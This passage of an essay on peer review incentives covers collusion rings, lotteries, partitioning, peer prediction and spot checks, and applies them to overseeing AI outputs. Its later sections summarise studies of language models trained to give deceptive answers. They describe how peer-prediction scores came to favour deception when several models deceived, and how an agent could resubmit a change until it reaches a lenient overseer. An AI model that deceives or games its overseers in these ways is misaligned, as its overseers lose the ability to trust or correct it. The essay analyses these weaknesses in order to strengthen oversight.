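On the ICLR data, a cap of 0.5 kept 90.8% of the best possible similarity. Xing and Brian report that earlier research found losses of 5–15%, though their own simulation lost only 3.2%. AAAI has since used a lottery at a conference with 22,495 papers. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* that the first round of assignment kept 97.2% of the maximum similarity, even with extra penalties for assigning past coauthors and reciprocal bidders. That round had no 2-cycles based on mutual bids, whereas the previous year's method would have produced 950.

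The loss depends on the cap, *Q*, and on how many good candidates each output has. An output that needs *k* evaluators must have at least *k*/*Q* people in its lottery, so three reviewers and a cap of 0.5 require six candidates. The loss is small if the sixth-best candidate is nearly as good as the first, but if only two people understand the output, the lottery will often assign it to someone who doesn't.

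Some of the protection can be had without reducing the similarity between reviewers and their papers. Suppose three reviewers suit three papers equally well and each paper needs one reviewer. If the probability of any pairing is capped at one half, the original programme scores an assignment the same whether each paper has two possible reviewers or three. Xu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on lotteries, changed the scoring so that each additional bit of probability on the same pairing counts for less. Giving all three reviewers a one-third chance at each paper then scores highest. AAAI's 2026 algorithm includes this change.

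The lottery also served honest bidders well. Of the 16,010 AAAI reviewers who made at least one positive bid, more than half received only papers they had bid on. Bidding therefore remains very useful to a colluder too, up to the cap.

### Looking for colluders in the bids

A conference that could identify colluders wouldn't need to impose a lottery on everyone else. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether bids reveal colluders. They added artificial rings of various sizes to two sets of bids they assumed were honest, one mostly real and one synthetic. They then ran several algorithms that search for groups whose members bid on one another's papers unusually often.

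The algorithms found some large, tightly connected rings but missed many smaller ones. When ten colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the best algorithm's list of suspects overlapped with the true ring by only 31%. This measure divides the number of colluders correctly named by the number of people in the list, the ring or both, so an algorithm that named ten people, five of them guilty, would score 33%. Undetected colluders were assigned to review up to 30% of one another's papers in one dataset and 24% in the other.

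A ring that chooses its members by topic is hard to detect because its bids look much like those of honest specialists in the same narrow topic, who have good reasons to bid on one another's papers. Zhou and colleagues built such rings, and the detectors they tried again gave limited evidence. Accusations based only on the strongest bids were accurate but identified few of the colluders.

A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest reviewers would flag more than 800 people at a conference the size of ICML 2026. Nobody could investigate them all properly, and an accusation alone could damage a career. A conference could reasonably use these tests to decide which reviews to read more closely, but not to punish anyone.

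The damage doesn't show up in published statistics either. In Xing and Brian's simulation of 6,000 papers, 70 honest papers lost their places when 5% of reviewers colluded in the most sophisticated way. The average quality of accepted papers barely changed, because the replacements were almost as good. Nearly all the harm falls on the people who wrote the 70 displaced papers.

### Deals between strangers

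Xing and Brian study people who, unlike friends in a ring, have no reason to trust each other. They post public messages looking for "bidding teammates" at a named conference, and each promises to bid on the other's paper and give it a high score if the bid succeeds.

It is puzzling that anyone keeps such a promise, because each partner does better by breaking it. Suppose receiving a favourable review adds 10 to a reviewer's payoff, and writing one subtracts 2 because of the effort and the risk of punishment. Once both partners have each other's papers, a reviewer whose partner writes the favourable review gets 8 by doing the same and 10 by reviewing honestly. If the partner doesn't write it, the reviewer gets −2 by writing one anyway and 0 by reviewing honestly. Honesty is better by 2 in both cases, because the review a partner writes doesn't affect the one they receive. This is a prisoner's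 dilemma, and raising the value of a favourable review from 10 to 1,000 doesn't change it. Two rational strangers who will never meet again would therefore both review honestly. Expecting this, they wouldn't bother to bid or even answer the message.

Since people do post these messages, Xing and Brian conclude that something must enforce the deals. Authors always see their own reviews, so a partner who breaks the promise gets caught. There is another big conference every two or three months. The online group persists between conferences, and its members can name anyone who cheats.

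With repeated dealings, let *b* be the value of a favourable review, *c* the cost of writing one, *s* the cost of using up a bid on the partner's paper, and *ρ* the probability that such a bid succeeds. Each round of cooperation brings in *ρb* on average and costs *ρc* + *s*. Someone who cheats keeps this round's benefit and avoids the cost, but loses the partnership. Let *δ* be the weight they give to the next round, which mostly reflects how likely the partnership is to continue. Cooperation is worthwhile if

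*δ* ≥ *c*/*b* + *s*/(*ρb*).

With *b* = 10, *c* = 2, *s* = 0.5 and *ρ* = 0.67, the threshold is about 0.27, which is easy to meet. Language models make it even easier, because they can write a convincing favourable review in minutes. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the share of people able to sustain such a deal rose from 68% to 92% when the effort of writing the review fell from 40% to 8% of its value.

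A lottery that reduces *ρ* to 0.31 raises the threshold in the example only to 0.36. It does more to weaken trust between the partners, because bids are private and a partner who doesn't get the paper may have lost the lottery or never bid. If an honest bid succeeds 67% of the time, an honest partner fails three times in a row only 3.5% of the time, so a suspicious partner can safely end the deal after three failures. At 31%, an honest partner fails three times in a row about a third of the time. Ending the deal that quickly would then destroy many genuine partnerships, but waiting longer lets a cheat collect favours for several rounds without bidding.

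Xing and Brian calculate how many failures partners should wait for before ending the deal. Without a lottery, waiting for three to five failures spares most honest partners and still deters cheats. With the lottery, sparing honest partners requires waiting for seven failures, but deterring cheats allows no more than five, so no rule does both. Xing and Brian therefore advise conferences to publish the cap, so that colluders know a failure is weak evidence of cheating.

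Lotteries seem to have this additional benefit, but its size is uncertain because the numbers come from a simulation with several inputs that no conference has measured, such as how much colluders value future deals. The argument also assumes that bids stay hidden. Partners might exchange screenshots of their bids, although someone could change a bid after taking one. The argument applies only to strangers, since old friends may not need to check on each other.

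### Marking down rivals

Reviewers who don't choose what they review can still steer the result through their scores. If a conference accepts a fixed number of papers, each low score a reviewer gives someone else's paper slightly improves the chances of their own. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on peer review of art in which competition led reviewers to behave strategically.

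How much an evaluator can gain by steering the outcome depends on the size of the competition. A reviewer of five ICML papers can move their own paper up by at most five places among more than 20,000, but a scientist who judges five of the nine other applicants for a single grant could gain a great deal.

The usual remedy is partitioning, in which the organisers divide the participants into two groups, have each group judge only the other's submissions, and choose a fixed number of winners from each group.

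This is strategyproof because no one's evaluations affect their own result. If Anna is in group 1, her submission competes only with others from group 1 for a fixed number of places, and only people in group 2 judge those submissions. She evaluates only group 2's submissions, so changing her evaluations can't help her, whatever anyone else reports. This would fail if the organisers combined the two groups into one ranking, because Anna could then push group 2's submissions below her own.

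Giving each group a fixed number of winners is unfair if one group happens to contain most of the good submissions. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, address this with Exact Dollar Partition. It refines their 2016 method, Dollar Partition, which could select more winners than planned. The refined method uses several groups and gives each evaluator an imaginary dollar to divide among the submissions they judge, all of which come from other groups. Each group gets places in proportion to the money its members receive.

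In the paper's example, eight people in four groups compete for five places, and the groups' shares come to about 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55 places. A lottery rounds each share up or down so that each group gets its exact share on average. The fourth group therefore gets two places slightly more than half the time and one place otherwise. Evaluators still can't improve their own chances, because their whole dollar always goes to other groups. They can move money between those groups, but this doesn't change their own group's share or its odds in the rounding. The method needs at least three groups to be useful, because with two equal groups, each gives all its money to the other, so each always gets half the places.

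In a US National Science Foundation pilot, applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and an applicant's own proposal earned bonus points if their ranking agreed with the consensus. This discourages marking down a strong rival, because the others will probably rank that rival highly. But Aziz and colleagues point out that the scheme isn't strategyproof, since applicants do best by guessing the others' rankings. An applicant who alone notices a fatal error in a popular proposal loses points by reporting it. Aziz and colleagues also warn that removing the bonus might be worse, because applicants would then benefit from marking down rivals.

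### The price in expertise

Partitioning rules out some good matches, because the best judge of a submission may be in the same group as its author. In *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) calculate how much this reduces the similarity between judges and their assigned submissions when each person has one submission and judges *k* others.

Suppose the organisers split *n* people into two equal groups at random. Of the *n* − 1 people other than Anna, *n*/2 are in the other group, so any given match for Anna is still allowed with probability (*n*/2)/(*n* − 1), which is slightly more than one half. The same holds for every match in the best unrestricted assignment, so a random split keeps at least half of the best total similarity on average. The result is usually better, because the software can replace the forbidden matches.

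A carefully chosen split can do better than a random one, but only up to a point. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chen each judge one submission. Only Anna understands Ben's work, only Ben understands Chen's, and only Chen understands Anna's. If each suitable match scores 1 and all others score 0, the best total is 3. Any division of three people into two groups puts two of them together, say Anna and Ben. Anna then can't judge Ben's work, and only the other two good matches remain, for a total of 2. So no split keeps more than two thirds. (Equal groups need an even number of people, but two such trios side by side lose the same fraction.)

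For a load of *k*, Dhull and colleagues use a circle of 2*k* + 1 people, each of whom can judge only the next *k* people's work. There are *k*(2*k* + 1) good matches. The best split, into *k* and *k* + 1 people, allows at most *k*(*k* + 1) of them. No method of splitting people into two groups can therefore guarantee more than

(*k* + 1)/(2*k* + 1)

of the best similarity. This is 2/3 for *k* = 1 and 4/7, or about 57%, for *k* = 3. Dhull and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this guarantee, apart from small complications when the numbers don't divide evenly.

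The total doesn't show that Ben's work now goes to somebody who knows nothing about it. A two-way split gives no guarantee to a principal who wants to protect the worst-served output, because in cases like this one every split leaves some submission with a similarity of zero.

More groups solve this problem. If Anna, Ben and Chen are each in a different group, all three good matches are allowed. Each person is linked to at most 2*k* others, the *k* people they judge and the *k* who judge them, so 2*k* + 1 groups are always enough to keep linked people apart without losing any similarity. With three reviews per person, seven groups are enough. But each group must choose its winners separately, and the smaller the groups, the more the result depends on which submissions happen to end up in the same group.

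The losses on real data are moderate. With one author per paper, a random split of the ICLR 2018 papers lost less than 20% of the similarity, and the best algorithm lost under 1% when each person reviewed one paper. But real papers have several authors, and many authors have several papers. If Anna wrote one paper with Ben, and Ben wrote another with Chen, all three people and both papers must be in the same group. Chains of coauthors can force a large part of a field into one group, which leaves the organisers little freedom to divide it.

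In their 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues extend partitioning to this case and find that the ICLR coauthor network did break into enough separate pieces. Excusing the most prolific authors from reviewing breaks the network up further. When Dhull and colleagues removed the 53 reviewers with more than three papers each, about 2% of the pool, the loss fell from 11.7% to 8.9%. Xu and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions about authorship, no strategyproof method can guarantee that one paper ranks above another whenever every reviewer who compares them prefers it.

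### Overseers with and without a stake

The lottery carries over fairly easily to some kinds of AI oversight. On many software teams, the person who wants a change merged also chooses who reviews it. If that person needs an AI agent's work approved to meet a deadline, they have a reason to pick a lenient colleague. Drawing the reviewer at random from everyone qualified removes this choice.

Random assignment also makes favouritism easier to prove. Suppose a colleague's changes go to overseers at random, and one overseer approves 95% of them while the others approve 70%. If that overseer is no more lenient than the others with anyone else's changes, luck is a very unlikely explanation after a hundred judgements.

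But AI outputs create some loopholes. An author has to wait months for another conference, whereas an agent can resubmit the same change in a minute. If each attempt has a 10% chance of reaching a friendly overseer, twelve attempts have a 72% chance of reaching at least one. Repeated versions of a change should therefore go back to the same overseer. Operators can also choose when to submit. A lottery among whoever is on duty gives no protection if only one person is on duty at three in the morning and the operator knows who it is. Small teams may be unable to use a lottery at all. If only two people understand the database and each change needs two reviewers, both must review every change.

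Partitioning applies more narrowly, to contests such as one in which several teams' agents compete for a single contract and the teams' engineers judge one another's results. Most oversight compares each output with a fixed standard. Suppose a regulator asked AI companies to test one another's models and approved every model that was safe enough. Marking down a rival's model wouldn't help a company's own model pass, so the incentive that partitioning removes wouldn't exist. The company could still win customers from the rival by marking its model down, and no division into groups would remove that motive.

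Partitioning also fails when everyone shares the same stake. It works on Anna because she cares about her own submission and has no influence over it. If Anna and all her colleagues work for the company that built the model, and their bonuses depend on its release, splitting them into two groups achieves nothing, because both groups want every verdict to be favourable. Drawing overseers by lottery from the same staff doesn't help either. The principal needs people whose pay and prospects don't depend on the release, which probably means outsiders whom the company neither chooses nor pays.

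Many overseers have no stake in the outcome. An annotator who compares two chatbot answers for a fixed fee usually doesn't care which one wins. A lottery would lose some expertise for no benefit, unless the principal has reason to fear that somebody might bribe annotators to influence the model. Partitioning doesn't apply, since annotators have no submissions of their own.

These annotators may still click without reading, and a strategyproof rule does not discourage it. Removing people with a stake may even reduce careful reading. A rival who wants a paper rejected has a strong motive to look for real errors in it, while a disinterested replacement has none unless the principal supplies one.

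## How can evaluators be rewarded for care when the right answer is unknown?

An evaluator with no stake in the verdict still needs a reason to read the work. The most direct way to supply one is a spot check, in which a trusted person evaluates a random sample of the outputs again and the principal penalises anyone whose report turns out to be badly wrong. Careful work then pays if

check rate × chance that a check exposes a careless report × penalty ≥ cost of care.

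Suppose an evaluator values the effort of careful reading at 10 euros, the principal rechecks 5% of reports, and a recheck exposes a careless report 30% of the time, since many careless reports are right by luck. To deter skimming, the penalty must be at least 10/(0.05 × 0.3), or about 667 euros. Few people would accept that risk for a small fee. If the principal can only take back a fee of 15 euros, even rechecking every report isn't enough, because the expected loss from skimming is 4.50 euros, less than the 10 euros of effort it saves.

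The formula also assumes that checks never fault a careful report. In peer review they often would, because careful experts disagree. If checks fault 30% of careless reports and 10% of careful ones, carelessness raises the chance that a checked report is faulted by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty must rise to 10/(0.05 × 0.2) = 1,000 euros to deter it. Careful evaluators then lose an average of 5 euros per output, which their fee has to cover.

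Large penalties are more practical when one person judges many outputs, as overseers often do. The principal can hold back part of the pay as a bonus that the evaluator forfeits at the first failed check. Over 200 outputs, someone who skims everything saves 2,000 euros of effort but has a 95% chance of failing at least one check, so a bonus of 2,150 euros, or 10.75 per output, is enough to deter skimming. It also deters skimming a single output, which saves 10 euros but puts 1.5% of the bonus, about 32 euros, at risk. But if 10% of careful reports would fail a check, a careful evaluator has a 63% chance of losing the bonus, and anyone who has lost it has no further reason to read. Skimming is also less likely to be caught if few outputs contain errors.

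With spot checks, each evaluator's reward depends only on their own report and the trusted one, so taking care is their best choice whatever the other evaluators do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) emphasise this advantage in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They had used such a system in a large university class, where students graded one another's work, and report that it worked well over three years.

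### Paying for predictions of a colleague's report

Trusted evaluators are often the scarcest, so economists have looked for ways to manage without them. One method, peer prediction, pays evaluators according to how their reports relate to others' reports. The obvious version pays two evaluators whenever they agree, but *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) shows with a small example why this can reward lying.

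A product is equally likely to be good or bad. Customers have a good experience with a good product 85% of the time and with a bad one 45% of the time. Maria tries it and has a bad experience. This lowers her opinion of the product, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next customer, Tom, will have a good experience. If her pay depends on agreeing with Tom, she should report a good experience that she didn't have.

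Miller and colleagues instead use Maria's report to forecast Tom's, and pay her according to the forecast's accuracy. The forecast gives Tom a 71% chance of reporting a good experience if Maria reports a good one, and a 54% chance if she reports a bad one. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to Tom's actual report. Under this rule, people get the highest expected score when the forecast matches what they believe.

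| Maria's report | Score if Tom reports "good" | Score if Tom reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| "Bad" | −0.62 | −0.77 |

After a bad experience, Maria expects −0.69 if she reports it honestly and −0.75 if she lies, provided Tom is honest. Honesty is also best after a good experience, and the same holds for Tom, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. (The scores are negative, but the principal can add a constant to everyone's pay.)

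Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If Tom always reports "good" without trying the product, Maria gets −0.34 by doing the same and −0.62 by reporting "bad", so she does better by copying him. Both also do better this way than if they were honest, since two honest customers average −0.63. Always reporting "bad" is a third equilibrium, though its results are worse than those of honesty.

Paying more per point doesn't solve this. If Tom is careful, trying the product raises Maria's expected score by only 0.024 compared with saying "good" without trying it. To cover an effort cost of 10 euros, each point has to be worth about 415 euros. At that rate, two customers who always say "good" each earn about 121 euros more per rating than two honest ones, and they also avoid the effort.

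### When a cheap signal pays better than the truth

Later schemes remove the reward for giving every output the same answer by comparing reports on several outputs. In a simple version, two evaluators gain a point when they agree about the same output and lose a point when their reports on two different outputs match. Two people who approve everything always agree in both comparisons, so they score zero. With the probabilities from the product example, honest evaluators agree about the same output 62.5% of the time and match on different outputs 54.5% of the time, so they average 0.08 points. The principal can run this scheme without knowing the 85% or the 45%.

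But suppose the outputs are code changes, half of them short, and both evaluators approve the short ones and reject the long ones without reading any. They always agree about the same change and match on different changes only half the time, so they score 0.5, about six times as much as honest evaluators. Gao and colleagues call a signal like length low-quality. It takes no effort to observe and looks the same to everyone, but it may give the principal no information about quality.

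They prove that no scheme based only on evaluators' reports can rule this out if the principal doesn't know in advance what patterns honest reports would show. Such a scheme rewards patterns among reports, but some signal that takes little effort to observe could produce the same patterns as careful reading, and the principal couldn't tell the difference from the reports. There are therefore always situations in which every evaluator prefers the equilibrium in which they all report the low-effort signal.

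A principal with a few trusted evaluators could spot-check some outputs and use peer prediction on the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that, if honesty is to be the best equilibrium for everyone, this requires at least as many checks as paying a flat fee for the unchecked outputs, and usually more, even though it draws on more information. Their proof covers all the schemes of this kind that they knew of, under mild conditions on the scoring.

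To see why, take the first spot-check example, in which care on a checked output saves an expected 200 euros in penalties (30% of 667). With a flat fee for unchecked outputs, a 5% check rate covers the 10-euro cost of care. Now suppose the principal also pays for agreement, and an evaluator who starts reading while the others judge by length loses 20 euros of agreement pay on each unchecked output. The checks must cover this loss too, so at a check rate *p*, care pays only if 200*p* − 20(1 − *p*) ≥ 10, which requires *p* to be at least 13.6%. The principal could instead leave the lazy equilibrium in place and make the honest one pay everyone more, but this also requires a check rate of at least 5%, because lazy evaluators agree more often than honest ones.

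The theorem is convincing as mathematics, but its practical importance depends on whether evaluators would find the lazy equilibrium. Strangers who label images at home may never settle on a shared shortcut, in which case peer prediction might work without any checks. Gao and colleagues describe the experiments as mixed, with participants reporting truthfully in some studies but colluding on uninformative answers in another. The comparison also counts only trusted checks and treats rewards as free, which suits grades or points but not a company that has to pay evaluators money. It also fixes the check rate in advance, so it doesn't cover a principal who checks more when reports look suspiciously uniform.

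A hierarchy can reduce the number of checks needed. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and others that places students in a tree, where trusted graders check only the top layer and peer prediction motivates the layers below. Students at the top have to be careful because they are checked, and students in each lower layer have to be careful to match those above them, so there is no equilibrium in which students grade without effort. The argument requires all students to know which layer they are in. An organisation with senior and junior overseers already has something like this tree.

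Whether peer prediction is worth using also depends on how one measures its benefit. In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that earlier comparisons had used at least three measures, which sometimes gave contradictory results. They propose rating each scheme by how much spot checking it is equivalent to, which would at least let a principal compare costs.

Yes-or-no reports create a further difficulty, because an evaluator may have formed a much finer opinion and must then decide how good an output has to be to get a yes. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Monroe, 2025) shows that for several well-known schemes, most of the equilibria that exist when evaluators see only "good" or "bad" disappear when they see finer differences in quality. Monroe designs a scheme with more stable cut-offs, which gives the principal more choice over where evaluators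 set theirs.

### Language models as the forecaster

Written reviews contain much more information than a yes or no, but the method of Miller and colleagues needs the probability of one report given another, which nobody can specify by hand for whole reviews. Lu, Xu and colleagues, in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, use a language model to estimate these probabilities. In their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM), the model calculates the probability of the text of Tom's review given Maria's, and Maria's score is the logarithm of that probability. Another language model first rewrites both reviews in a standard form, so that similar writing styles don't raise the score.

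A reviewer who only paraphrases the abstract would still help the forecasting model predict Tom's review a little. To avoid rewarding this, the second mechanism, the Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM), also shows the model the abstract. Paraphrasing the abstract then doesn't improve the forecast, so Maria earns more only for points that Tom also noticed and that the abstract doesn't suggest.

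Lu and colleagues tested both mechanisms on 300 papers from ICLR 2020, when reviewers rarely used AI. In 500 trials each, they scored a human review against another human review of the same paper, then replaced the first with a review by GPT-4 or its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5. On average, both scored human reviews highest, then GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5's, but individual comparisons were much less reliable.

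| How often the human review scored higher | GPPM | GSPPM |
|---|---|---|
| Against a GPT-3.5 review | 71% | 76% |
| Against a GPT-4 review | 56% | 66% |

Pay can reward care as long as care raises the average score, but unreliable scores can still make individuals' pay unfair. If errors were independent from paper to paper, someone who wrote five reviews would outscore GPT-4 on the same five papers about 79% of the time. Over fifty papers, the figure would exceed 99%, so this kind of pay suits overseers, who would judge many more outputs, better than conference reviewers.

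Both models are now old, so the test doesn't show how well the mechanisms would distinguish people from a current model. The theory also shows only that honest effort is approximately an equilibrium if the forecasts are accurate and the other reviewer is careful. It doesn't rule out equilibria in which reviewers make little effort. The second review was human in every trial, so the experiment didn't test what happens when both reviewers submit AI text, which would presumably be easy to predict.

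### Peer prediction among AI models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the same idea to AI models instead of people. Several models answer a question, and another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one answer before and after seeing a second one. The model that gave the second answer scores

log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer).

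Nobody needs to know the right answer. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to judge, because it only has to detect whether one answer makes another more likely.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a measure of its size) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they generated new answers with four copies of such a model, one of them instructed to deceive. Using 120,000 pairs of answers, they trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had 135 million parameters. Asking a model of that size, or one with 7 billion parameters, to rate the answers directly worked less well.

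In further tests, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. Direct ratings did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and worked even when the expert was less than a hundredth of the size of the models it scored. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies heavily on the answer it sees, and a misleading answer makes its forecast worse than it would a stronger expert's.

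But the detailed results varied with the expert and the subject. An expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored an honest model above its deceptive counterpart on 80% of questions, while one with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44% for the same pair. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert were negatively correlated with correctness. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best, so some trusted answers are still necessary. Across topics, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

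In the most worrying failure, with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured honesty when one participant was deceptive but favoured deception when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, though its results were mixed with three deceivers. The main theorem makes honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium, but it assumes each model has only one private answer, which excludes the low-effort second signal in Gao and colleagues' argument. Models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions, so that one model's wrong answer helps predict another's.

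### Rewarding what looks like care

Conferences usually take a simpler approach and ask people to judge the reviews. NeurIPS, for example, honours "Top Reviewers". Miller and colleagues objected to this kind of arrangement long ago, because judging takes effort that could go into more reviews, and the principal must still motivate the judges.

The judges can also be biased toward longer reviews. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) report an experiment at NeurIPS 2022. They lengthened ten real reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding information, by copying in the reviewed paper's abstract, repeating the summary in other sections and writing out the multiple-choice answers as text. Then they randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers and meta-reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored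 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the criterion with the largest gain was coverage of all the required aspects.

Authors are no better at judging reviews. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after controlling for length and quality. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes releasing reviews to authors in stages, so that they can give feedback without retaliating for a bad score. That could reduce this bias, but it wouldn't stop authors from favoring longer reviews.

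Ratings of reviews provide some information about their quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which reviewers read an invented manuscript with known flaws, and editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that found more of them. But if high ratings earn a bonus, reviewers can get it either by finding flaws or by padding their reviews, and padding is much quicker, especially with a language model.

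There is little good evidence on whether awards, fees or free conference registration make reviewers more careful. A flat fee or free registration for everyone may help with recruitment but doesn't reward care. A prize for the best reviewers could reward care if the winners are selected accurately enough. Suppose the prize is free registration worth 500 euros, and a reviewer has five papers, each of which takes extra effort that the reviewer values at 10 euros. Being careful is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. That is a large effect to expect when only a tenth of reviewers win and evaluators of the same review disagree about 30% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal plan a randomised trial of credits for reviewing at a software engineering workshop, but its main measure is punctuality, which doesn't show whether a review was careful.

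Srinivasan and Morgenstern propose awarding credits without asking anyone to rate a review. A reviewer first predicts a colleague's score for the paper, then sees a third reviewer's score and revises the prediction. The third reviewer earns more if their score made the prediction more accurate. Padding a review earns nothing, since only the scores count, but honesty is again a reviewer's best strategy only if the others are honest too.

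### When every evaluator has the same AI tool

When evaluators are paid for agreeing with each other, an AI tool gives them a nearly ideal way to do so with little effort. Each of them can paste the output into the same popular model and copy its verdict, and they will agree far more often than careful people do. Payment for agreement then rewards delegation, even among strangers who would never have settled on a shared rule such as "approve the short ones" by themselves.

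*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reward careful evaluators without rewarding those who copy an AI's answers. The principal has an AI model label the outputs and groups them by label. Within each group, evaluators gain when they agree about the same output and lose when their reports on different outputs match. Two evaluators who copied the same answers the principal's model gave would approve everything in one group and reject everything in the other, so their gains and losses would cancel. Careful evaluators still gain because they tend to disagree with the AI about the same outputs.

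Zhang and colleagues tested this on comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 comparisons of two AI answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheat, for which guessing gives 0.5. On the comparisons, the new method averaged 0.85, against 0.70 without the AI labels. In the worst tenth of cases, the method without AI labels scored 0.43 or below, so cheats tended to outscore real workers. On the comments, the AI labels raised the average by only 0.01 or 0.02.

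The repair works best if the principal's model is the same one the evaluators copied. Even then, two runs of that model were still more similar than the strongest version of the theory allows. The weaker version covers people who copy some answers and judge the rest honestly, but not those who form their own judgement and then blend it with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues consider blending unrealistic for cheats, who want to avoid the work of judging. But blending seems natural for an overseer who reads a code change, sees that an AI reviewer disagrees, and gives way.

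Peer prediction also needs at least two people to judge the same output. Conferences already assign several reviewers to each paper, so they could use it with little extra work, but a software team with one reviewer per change would need many more readings. For 1,000 changes, single review with 5% spot checks takes 1,050 readings, whereas two reviews of everything take 2,000. The team could assign second reviewers to only some of the changes, but if it needs a second reading, it might as well choose a reviewer it trusts.

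Spot checks are better at discouraging evaluators from copying an AI's verdict, but only if the trusted evaluator doesn't rely on the same AI. If they do, a copied verdict will usually match the trusted one even when both are wrong. If this cuts the chance of exposure from 30% to 3%, the penalty in the first example has to rise from 667 euros to 6,667. Trusted evaluators should therefore record their own verdict before they see the AI's.

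## Why does careful checking cost more to sustain as AI becomes more accurate?

A spot check can expose a careless overseer only if the overseer let an error through. In the earlier example, a check exposed a careless report 30% of the time, and a penalty of 667 euros deterred skimming. But if an AI is right 99% of the time, an overseer who approves everything unread is also right 99% of the time, so a check exposes this overseer only 1% of the time. To deter skimming, the penalty then has to rise to 10/(0.05 × 0.01) = 20,000 euros.

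The more reliable an AI is, the more it costs to motivate somebody to check it, which Bastani and Cachon (2025) call the human–AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary from Wharton, where both work, describes three ways a rational manager might respond: put off adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. Any of these can be sensible for the manager even if a good AI with a careful overseer would produce the best results.

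### Paying for the AI's accuracy

Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out a simple model of the problem in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The AI's answer is wrong with probability *p*. The overseer chooses an effort *e* from 0 to 1, where 0 means submitting the AI's answer unread. If the AI's answer is wrong, the overseer catches and corrects it with probability *q*(*e*), so the submitted answer is wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

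In the easiest case to calculate, *q*(*e*) = *e*, effort costs the overseer *e*²/2 euros, and the principal pays *R* euros for each correct answer. The overseer then expects to gain

*R*(1 − *p*(1 − *e*)) − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the overseer's expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*. The overseer does best where these rates are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.8, the principal must therefore pay *R* = 0.8/*p*.

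| AI error rate | Reward needed per correct answer | Average pay at effort 0.8 | Average pay at effort 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €8 | €7.84 | €7.20 |
| 1% | €80 | €79.84 | €79.20 |
| 0.1% | €800 | €799.84 | €799.20 |

The effort costs only 0.32 euros in every row, and the careful overseer always earns 0.64 euros more than the careless one. The rest of the principal's spending goes to rewarding the overseer for correct answers that the AI would have given anyway.

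The overseer's effort depends on what they believe *p* to be. With a reward of 80 euros, an overseer who thinks the AI errs half as often as it does puts in an effort of 0.4 instead of 0.8. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies this kind of misjudgement and argues that it helps determine whether a more capable AI improves the joint result.

Effort can also drop suddenly as the AI improves. If each additional unit of effort is equally burdensome, an overseer does best to check either fully or not at all. An overseer who gains 50 euros by catching an error and spends 1 euro's worth of effort on a reliable check should check every output while more than 1 in 50 contains an error, and none once errors are rarer than that. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives a similar drop, in which a small improvement in the AI's reliability makes people cut their effort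 so abruptly that total productivity falls.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people put in less effort as AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to simply accept the recommended candidate. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference. The experiment doesn't show how much extra pay would have restored the lost effort.

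### Can a cleverer payment rule avoid the problem?

Paying a fixed sum per correct answer is crude, so one might hope that a better rule would cost less. Yin and colleagues prove two results about this. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, sustaining any given level of effort costs at least *C*/*p* per output, where *C* is a constant that depends on the effort wanted. The second result covers every rule that depends only on which answers were correct, plus chance, and that never pays less for more correct answers. For an overseer who cares only about average pay, the cost is at least

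*C* log(1/*p*).

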